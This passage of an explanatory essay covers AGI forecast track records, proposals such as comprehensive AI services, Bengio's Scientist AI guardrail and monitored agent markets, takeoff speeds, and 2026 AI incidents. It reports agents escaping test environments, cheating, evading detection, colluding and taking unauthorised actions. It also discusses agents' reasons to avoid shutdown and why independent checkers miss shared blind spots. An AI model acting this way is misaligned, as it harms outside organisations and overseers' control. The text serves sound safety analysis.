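| AI researchers, 2024 | AI will solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis around 2054 | Wrong by 28 years |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, July 2025 | Schmidt's forecast for mathematics is fantasy | Wrong |
| Musk | Chatbots smarter than humans in 2025 | Wrong |
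| Altman | Fully autonomous AIs in the workforce in 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of all code by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | Undecided |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | A detailed path to automated AI research in 2027 | Undecided; 70–90% of the predicted pace so far |

Professional forecasters and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) were also too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives predictions for the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, and the public 3. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

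Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or national output by now. So far, doubts about fast adoption have proved more accurate than doubts about what AI can do.

### The AAAI survey

Doubters often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran for a report it published in March 2025. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The survey as a whole received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 20% of respondents were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. According to The Decoder, 53% were in North America.

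The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent AI researchers in general. Few worked at companies, where researchers see unreleased results but also have a financial interest in scaling. The wording matters more than the sample because the question covers all current approaches, not just language models, and has no deadline. If a company added a new learning method to a language model next year and reached AGI, the 76% could still say they had been right. The result is evidence of what experts thought of existing methods, but not of how far away AGI is.

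Since then, scaling and reinforcement learning have achieved far more than most experts expected, but they haven't produced a system that meets the more demanding definitions of AGI. It is not yet clear whether the majority was right. AAAI does not appear to have repeated the survey. It followed the report with video discussions, and AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents the discussion on AGI.

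The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is newer but covers different questions. For example, its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public said 2037.

### Two revisions and what they rested on

Ryan Greenblatt became less confident of early AGI after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His probability for 2033 fell from 50% to 45%.

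Greenblatt had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might cause a sudden jump, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that summer, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years and reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days. If that continues, public models will go from 27 hours to two working weeks (80 hours) around May 2027, eight months earlier than he expected. His estimate of the pace was too low, but nobody can score his 15% forecast until 2029.

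On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between roughly 15 and 40 hours. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-term trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her estimate because progress seemed to have sped up.

By March 5, Cotra thought her forecast of 24 hours was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledged that this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of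 the year, if anyone could measure it.

The January forecast currently looks better than the March one. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the 24 hours forecast in January, and another six weeks at the same pace would bring it to about 35. METR has changed its tasks since January, so this isn't a perfect test, but even allowing for the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the figure would be well below 100 hours.

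Cotra had made a different mix of errors the year before. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue.

### Why both sides go wrong

Doubters often say a task requires an ability that AI lacks, and then AI does the task without it. In late 2025 many people in the industry thought agents would stay unreliable until developers solved continual learning or made another fundamental advance. Andrej Karpathy predicted that good agents would take about a decade, but two months later he tried new coding agents and compared them to a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin notes that developers had made no visible progress on the supposed obstacles. The models had simply become less likely to make a mistake at each step, so they could finish much longer tasks.

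Slow early progress can also mislead forecasters. Todd admits he used to underrate small improvements in low test scores. If a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and four more doublings turn 4% into 64%. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

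When AI quickly masters a task that a doubter said it could not do, that is still evidence against the doubter's view. If LeCun's theory implied that language models could not learn how tables work, their success counts against the theory, even if he can name another task they fail at.

Believers tend to assume that an AI that can do one difficult task has the other abilities a person who could do it would have. Someone who can do a day of difficult programming could probably also run a small café. In 2026, when leading models could often complete software tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours, the company Andon Labs put an AI agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. After two months, the café's bank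 balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000, though Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people fail too.

### Current forecasts

Forecasts of "AGI" can differ by decades partly because they are about different events:

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027 |
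| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, as reported in early 2026 | AI passes a fixed set of tests, which for "strong" AGI includes robotics | About 2030 |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
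| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Median 2116 |

The first two forecasts, from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They are based mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The forecasters estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

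The group has moved its dates back and forth. When *AI 2027* was published, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, later moved his forecast for superintelligence to about 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 up to mid-2028. Changing a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, but such large swings suggest that the dates could move by years again in the next report.

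Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only AI research. A system could become superhuman at that and still lack the data to learn other professions. Believers may be repeating their usual mistake of inferring general ability from success at one task, although a superhuman AI researcher would be better placed than a chess program to acquire the missing abilities.

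Tadepalli doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as Anthropic's staff report. In a survey by OpenAI, its median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, compared with the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's informal polls. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

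*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the Metaculus and 2023 survey figures. Estimates of the time until AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, had fallen from about 50 years to about five. To meet the site's test for strong AGI, a single system must pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car.

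The 2023 survey shows how much wording matters. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, yet the median forecast for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap to the extra time needed for deployment, but the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. The two medians can't both be right, so neither is a dependable forecast.

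Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI's effects on society will take decades, so they could be right even if every capability forecast in the table came true on time. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a doubter's claim that is easier to test, since its title gives the date.

### How much weight a track record deserves

When an event happens, forecasters who thought it likely deserve more credit than those who didn't. Someone who had given a 50% chance of AI solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027 would have given it about seven times the probability Todd did. If we had trusted the two equally before, we should now favour that forecaster over Todd by about seven to one on similar questions.

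The result applies mainly to similar questions, those about difficult tasks with checkable answers. It provides little evidence about who is right about cafés or hospital management. Several correct forecasts can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Tests of mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering all depend on the skills that reinforcement learning improves most, so someone who foresaw that one trend could get all three right.

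One group of forecasters expected AGI early, with half expecting AI to outperform people at everything by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. This record is a good reason to consult them about next year's scores, but it supports their 2030 date only if those scores lead to general ability, which doubters dispute.

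Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has few resolved forecasts by which to judge anyone. Better bets would help, such as the one Marcus proposed in May 2022, when he offered Musk $100,000 if AI could do at least three of five tasks in 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI is already close on the last task, but no robot can yet cook in whatever kitchen it enters. Marcus chose tasks from several kinds of work so that success at mathematics alone cannot win the bet, and he fixed the pass mark in advance, which prevents either side from changing the definition of success later.

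## Tools, services and specialised systems instead of a single general agent

Most AGI forecasts concern a single system that can do nearly everything a person can, but advanced AI could take other forms, some of which might be easier to control. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car.

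AI agents are more worrying than tools because many goals would give an agent a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could lead to humans permanently losing control. The paper's proposal and two others are meant to provide the benefits of general intelligence without relying on a single general agent. None of the three depends on the claim that intelligence is never truly general. The example of designing a vaccine against a new virus shows how each would work.

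### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) expects general ability to come from many AI services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, then stops. A superhuman translation service might need deep knowledge of chemistry and history, but its training would reward it only for using that knowledge to translate. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover any task, including AI research.

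For the vaccine, one service would model the virus's proteins, another would propose which to target, and a third would look for ways each proposal could cause harm. Others would plan manufacturing and analyse trial data. People would choose between the proposals and approve the spending, animal experiments and human trials. No system would have the goal of ending the epidemic, so none would have a reason to seize laboratories or kidnap test subjects.

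The argument depends on whether combined services can do whatever a general agent could, at a similar cost. If they can, there is little reason to build the agent, which Drexler says would offer "no compelling value". He acknowledges that people could use the same services to build a dangerous agent anyway, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Scientist AI

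Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes a single system that knows as much as possible but has no goals and almost no ability to act. The core of this system, called Scientist AI, is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05.

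Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. The first is contextualisation, which records most text as something a particular person said and treats only measurements, proofs and the results of running code as fact. Given the sentence "I don't want to be shut down", the Predictor would have to explain why someone wrote it, whereas an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences.

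The second, consequence-invariance, means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people see its answers. A system rewarded when its real-world forecasts prove accurate could learn to make them come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. The Predictor instead trains on a fixed set of data, which it cannot influence.

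To design a vaccine, researchers would use the system to choose experiments. It would assign probabilities to competing theories about the virus and favour the experiment with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain}=H(\text{theory})-\mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{theory}\mid\text{outcome})\right]$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose one theory says a vaccine should target protein A, another says protein B, and the two are equally likely. A test of a vaccine against A would show protection with probability 90% if the first theory is true and 10% if the second is. Whatever the result, one theory ends up 90% likely, and uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47. A test with the same expected result under both theories would leave the uncertainty at 1 bit. People would run the chosen experiment and add the result to the data.

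The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of serious harm if it does, $p_1$, and if it doesn't, $p_0$. It withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose. Raising the risk from one in a million to one in 10,000 counts about as much as raising it from 1% to 50%, because both multiply the odds by about 100. A strict threshold would therefore catch small increases in the risk of catastrophe. It might also block useful vaccine research, since some knowledge about defeating a virus could help an attacker make a worse one.

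The argument depends on this training not producing hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. If a disaster required 20 such errors, each with an independent 10% chance, its probability would be $10^{-20}$. But a hidden goal would make the errors happen together, so the paper's theorem has to assume that training does not favour dangerous Predictors. Consequence-invariance supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, or dangers that nobody could infer from the training data.

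### A patchwork of specialised agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. For a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while an orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results. They expect such networks partly because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, which leaves a market for cheaper specialised agents.

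In the vaccine project, an orchestrator might buy protein modelling from one company's agent and a manufacturing plan from another's, then hire a human-run laboratory to do the tests. The network would not need an overall designer, and people might not notice when it became generally intelligent. A better orchestrator could suddenly make existing agents much more capable. Tomašev and colleagues therefore see the patchwork as a danger to prepare for, as well as a form of AI that could be easier to govern.

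Under this proposal, the market in which the agents trade would have few, closely monitored connections to the outside world. For example, an agent that designs genetic sequences could order DNA only through a monitored gateway and with a human check. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and permissions that match its registered role. Before taking a high-stakes job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous.

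Dividing work among specialised agents should lower risk because overseers can see transactions between agents more easily than they can understand the reasoning inside a neural network. This works only if dangerous abilities depend on those transactions. If a single agent could design a biological weapon alone, overseers monitoring transactions might see nothing unusual.

### Why agents may win in the market

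The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is economic. People want a task done rather than advice on how to do it, and waiting for human approval slows the work. If a project has 100 steps that each take an AI a minute, the AI can finish in less than two hours, but the project takes more than three months if a person needs a day to approve each step.

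Drexler replies that people will hand over decisions that require speed, but have little reason to hand over strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and they can choose from a list of good options. His argument is convincing for vaccines, because trials take months anyway and the law requires human approval, but much less so for software or financial trading, where a rival could gain a decisive advantage by removing human approval.

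Branwen's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to try and how long to think. It can also choose to only answer questions, so he concludes that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This holds for an ideal agent, but a real agent has to learn when not to act.

Scientist AI is a partial answer, because its method for choosing experiments provides one of these advantages without rewarding the system for changing the world. But nobody has shown that it would learn as efficiently as an agent. A Predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the Predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then does it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan a tool can find may be to use the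 tool itself as an agent. For example, an honest planner might correctly report that the fastest way to get a vaccine is to connect the planner to the laboratory's robots.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that Drexler's proposal faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo, for example, had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing about them, and could not see how separate services would share it. Someone also has to keep the whole of a vaccine project in mind, because a strange trial result might mean the team chose the wrong protein at the start.

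A service that coordinated the others would therefore need broad knowledge and long-term plans, making it much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into smaller services too. The dispute is then about how much this division would reduce performance. Ngo also expects companies to remove people who can't improve on the AI's decisions, until a combined system pursues an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

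### Aims that nobody chose

A group of AI systems can also behave as if it had a goal that none of its designers intended. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. In a vaccine project, agents that design candidates might send more work to testing agents that approve weak ones. Both would then benefit from lower standards, even if nobody had told them to cheat.

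Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that interacting services could develop such behaviour and called for more research. He also argued that collusion is fragile, because developers can train different systems separately and use them to check one another. This defence depends on the systems having different blind spots. Three checkers that each miss 10% of dangerous plans would together miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if they were copies of one model with the same blind spots.

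Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for suspicious patterns in the agents' transactions, as regulators do in financial markets. They also describe a problem with isolating the market, which they call leakage. The agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but every channel through which they do so is a possible route for harm. Human checks may not be enough either, because the agents could produce more requests than people can review.

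### What developers built instead

Drexler overestimated the demand for narrow services. The leading companies sell general models that can program, do mathematics and operate a computer, and the same model can do many of the jobs he would have divided between services. Users can still limit such a model to one task, with few permissions and a fixed stopping point. This preserves part of his proposal, since he never required a service to have narrow knowledge. But these limits are settings that the user can change, and the model can do far more without them.

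Branwen's economic prediction has held up better. CNA reported in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half. According to Fortune, OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. The evidence for his claim about intelligence is more mixed. Language models gained much of their knowledge without acting in the world, though reinforcement learning then made them more capable.

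Large teams of agents now exist too, though they don't closely fit the patchwork hypothesis. CNN reported that Anthropic had about 950 Claude agents search DNA databases for 21 hours. The company said they had found a new enzyme system, though a scientist has disputed how original the finding was. The agents were all Claude, so their joint ability came more from running a capable general model many times than from combining different specialists. As single models become more general, controls on trade between agents will catch fewer of the dangers.

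Those controls could still help when general agents interact, but the agent economy is growing largely without them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether someone designed them and how freely they connect to the human economy. Agents that buy things through their owners' existing accounts form an economy that is almost entirely unplanned and open, so in practice they are taking part in the ordinary economy.

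### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had published a detailed design, a mathematical safety argument and some experiments, but no working Scientist AI. The July safety paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. LawZero's research page includes tests in which existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. These results may help researchers understand whether a model can detect that it is in training, but they don't test the central claim that a very capable Predictor would have no goals.

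LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Scientist AI will first act as a guardrail for agents such as Claude and Gemini, blocking actions that seem too likely to cause harm. This avoids having to persuade people to give up agents. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that such a predictor would still need independent verification and operational controls. For example, if an agent proposed a software patch, the predictor could forecast the consequences, but other safeguards would have to check the forecast and limit the damage if it was wrong.

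The early guardrail may lack the safety properties that make the proposal attractive, because the 2025 plan was to adapt an existing frontier model first and train a Predictor from scratch only later. An adapted model could keep the human-like drives and other flaws that the full design is meant to avoid. The plan also requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, which will be expensive. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million. Anthropic spends about that much on computing every two days, so LawZero will probably need a leading company's models, or far more public money, to keep up with the agents it wants to guard.

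## Whether slower progress would be safer

Developers could also make AI safer by developing it more slowly instead of changing its design. In autumn 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they favoured slowing down. People who doubt that AGI is near often find the delay they expect reassuring. Whether delay would help depends on which part of the process is slow.

### Late arrival and gradual arrival

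Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts notes that it is generally unclear what would count as a takeoff.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now grows at about 3%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Someone would therefore build a slightly worse AGI first, and that would already transform the economy.

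History mostly supports gradual acceleration. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such jumps only before 3000 BC.

But output can jump even when the technology improves steadily, as the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows 3%. Starting from 100, total output rises to 106, 121, 172 and then 367. It more than doubles in the fourth year, before it has doubled over any complete four-year period, so Christiano's test counts the takeoff as fast. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson instead measured takeoff by the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, which he estimated at about three years. *Davidson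 on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down even though it has no sudden jumps.

For safety, the important interval is between AI whose faults people can see and survive, and AI they could not stop. That interval could be long or short whenever AGI arrives, so there are four possibilities, and each has defenders:

- **Early and gradual:** Dwarkesh Patel forecasts superintelligence by 2030, but expects companies to release flawed versions first.
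- **Early and sudden:** Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, would not rule out superhuman AI within a year or two, and expected human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence.
- **Late and gradual:** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society.
- **Late and sudden:** Steven Byrnes thinks superintelligence needs a method that nobody has yet found, and that it will improve extremely quickly once someone finds it.

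### Why gradual progress could be safer

The case for gradual progress has four parts:

1. Faults appear while AI is still too weak for them to cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers can correct their methods before building something much stronger.
3. Governments and other institutions have time to adapt.
4. Rival developers stay close together, so none can overpower the rest.

Driverless cars illustrate the first two. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo began with safety drivers in a limited area of suburban Phoenix, where the roads formed a grid and the weather was predictably sunny. The company used what it learned there to improve the cars. By June 2026, they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people had on the same roads.

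A fault takes time to correct, so the harm it can do depends on how quickly new models appear. Suppose a company needs nine months to find a fault in its training, understand it and fix it. If it trains a new generation once a year, the fix will be ready for the next one. If it trains one every three months, two more generations will have the fault, and each will be more capable of doing harm than the last.

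Pace also affects how far ahead a leading company gets. If some ability doubles every $d$ months, a company that is $\ell$ months ahead has

$$2^{\ell/d}$$

times as much of it as its nearest rival. With a three-month lead, that is 1.8 times at the 3.6-month doubling time METR measured for AI's time horizon, but eight times if the ability doubles every month. A longer time horizon is not the same as more power, but the same calculation applies to anything that grows exponentially.

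Institutions have begun to adapt, though companies still take part in risk assessments voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk that agents working inside AI companies could start operating outside the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. Extra years would help hospitals and power grids even more, because they change slowly.

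### Idle hardware

One objection is that a late advance could be more sudden than an early one. If general intelligence depends on a new idea, companies keep adding chips before anyone finds it. This can create a hardware overhang, in which the world has far more computing power than the new kind of AI needs. If the stock of AI computing keeps growing about sixteenfold every three years, the same discovery made three years later could immediately run on about sixteen times as much hardware.

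Critics of a deliberate pause use the same argument. If a company stops training for a year while its computing power grows 2.6-fold, its next training run can be 2.6 times as large as its last. That is a bigger step than usual, but the resulting model need not be better than the one the company would have had without a pause, and its safety researchers will have had an extra year. The company could also increase the size of its runs in stages after the pause. An overhang is therefore a stronger reason to plan how a pause ends than to reject one.

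Plentiful hardware can also make the effects of a discovery less sudden. The first version of a new method is usually inefficient, and a company with an enormous cluster can make it useful years before anyone could run it on a small cluster. Ryan Greenblatt expects someone to automate much of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. An overhang would then lead to a sudden takeoff only if the new method were nearly useless until it was almost finished.

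### Byrnes on brain-like AI

That is what Byrnes expects. His argument runs:

1. Language models will not become superintelligent, but AI that learns in the way the brain does could.
2. The brain's way of learning has a fairly simple core, which researchers have not yet worked out.
3. Without the whole core, brain-like AI will do nothing impressive that existing AI cannot already do.
4. Once it does something impressive, it will need very little further research to reach superintelligence.
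5. So it will arrive abruptly.

Byrnes guesses that the research in step 4 would take between zero and 30 person-years. A team of 100 could do 30 person-years of work in less than four months. He contrasts his guess with *AI 2027*, which he says puts the same stage at millions of person-years.

He also thinks this AI would be harder to make safe. A language model picks up many human habits by imitating text people wrote, and it often reasons in words that its developers can read. Brain-like AI would learn mainly from its own experience and rewards, so it would not start with those habits, and its thoughts would be patterns of activity that nobody had learned to interpret. Years of safety research on language models might be of little use. Reinforcement learning is already narrowing this difference between language models and brain-like AI.

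Greenblatt disputes steps 3 and 4. He expects researchers to build weaker versions first, combine them with language models, and train them partly on human examples, all of which would make progress smoother. He thinks going from automated AI research to far greater abilities would probably take six months to a few years. Another objection to step 3 is that evolution built the brain through small changes that were mostly useful in themselves, so a partial copy should be useful too. But engineers might not copy the parts in the order they evolved, and a partial copy might then do nothing useful, just as a copy of a modern steam engine might not run until the last piece was in place.

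Evidence from Go supports both sides. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned without any human games, reached roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player after 15 hours of one training run and was better than any human after 40. Yet Go programs as a whole took many years to go from beginner to champion. Greenblatt estimates that, when developers use computing power efficiently, a strongly superhuman player takes 30 to 300 times as much of it as a skilled one. A company whose computing power grew 2.6-fold a year would need about three and a half to six years for that increase. If it discovered the training method on a small machine while already owning a large cluster, it might need only weeks to make the same improvement.

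Byrnes's scenario therefore depends heavily on both the hardware overhang and his guess about how much research would remain. Nobody can check that guess, because nobody has the algorithm. But if he is right, slowing only language models could make AI more dangerous by encouraging researchers to look for the new method.

### More developers

Delay could also let more people build AGI. If algorithms and chips keep improving at the rates Epoch AI estimates, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $450,000 in three years. Even if the computing requirement only halved each year, the run would cost $57 million. Three companies might agree on safety rules, but hundreds of organisations probably would not, and one careless organisation could cause a disaster.

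Costs fall this quickly only if research on better methods continues, so a slowdown that included that research would keep advanced AI expensive for longer. A company that slowed down alone would mainly lose its lead. At half its rival's pace, it would lose a three-month lead in six months. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI at all either deprives people of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments.

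The same spread of technology makes any one company less likely to dominate the world, because it would have many close rivals. People who worry most about one group seizing power therefore have more reason to welcome the spread than people who worry about accidents or terrorism.

### Losing influence without a sudden event

Even if AI progress has no jumps and few accidents, people could lose control of their future. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental progress could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and government. All three serve people partly because they need people to function. A government, for example, depends on its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, politicians would have less reason to care what citizens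 wanted.

Each step toward relying on AI could seem sensible. A bank that lets AI approve loans may make better decisions and beat banks that don't, and a government that uses AI to draft its laws may get better laws. People could lose influence this way without any AI system being hostile or any particular decision being an obvious mistake. That influence could also be hard to recover, because people would have to work through institutions that no longer depended on them.

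Skorburg argues that AI's unreliability currently protects people from a sudden takeover, but that companies will make AI reliable largely by rebuilding human work around it. He worries more about this rebuilding than about an AI rebellion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. But people could interrupt it. While they still had enough influence, voters could require human approval for certain decisions or give citizens a share of AI's profits.

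This argument shows that gradual progress is not enough to make AI safe, but not that sudden progress would be better. A rapid change could take away the same influence and leave people less time to protect it. The argument mainly weakens the first part of the case for gradual progress, because people may not recognise a slow loss of influence as a fault.

### What happened after the incidents of 2026

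The case for gradual progress assumes that people respond to warnings. Several warnings came in 2026, when AI agents in training or testing got out of their test environments and interfered with other organisations' computer systems. Critics blamed many of the incidents on companies' poor security, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) objects to the popular description of the agents as rogue, but reports that the incidents led worried researchers to call for a slowdown.

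Some of the warnings arrived late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 records of its tests and disclosed three incidents in July. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in records the search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In the seven months between January and August, AI's time horizon would grow almost fourfold if it doubled every 3.6 months, but only by half if it doubled once a year. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, also criticise OpenAI's disclosure, saying that agents began escaping inside the company in May but that it revealed little until the end of July.

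People corrected some problems quickly once they knew about them. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute used to allow internet access in such tests as standard practice, but no longer does.

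Changing the pace of development has been harder. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. On September 28 OpenAI also delayed a new model, according to Ortutay. That month Amodei called for companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention could keep up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 seven weeks after announcing the delay, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the same month. The companies may still have slowed down, since they might otherwise have released stronger models or released them sooner, but outsiders can't tell. Cotra says companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and wants independent investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence.

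Canadian officials also reviewed reports that AI agents had tried to hack a government website. Painter (2026) told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A hearing can lead to a law, but it does not limit AI training by itself.

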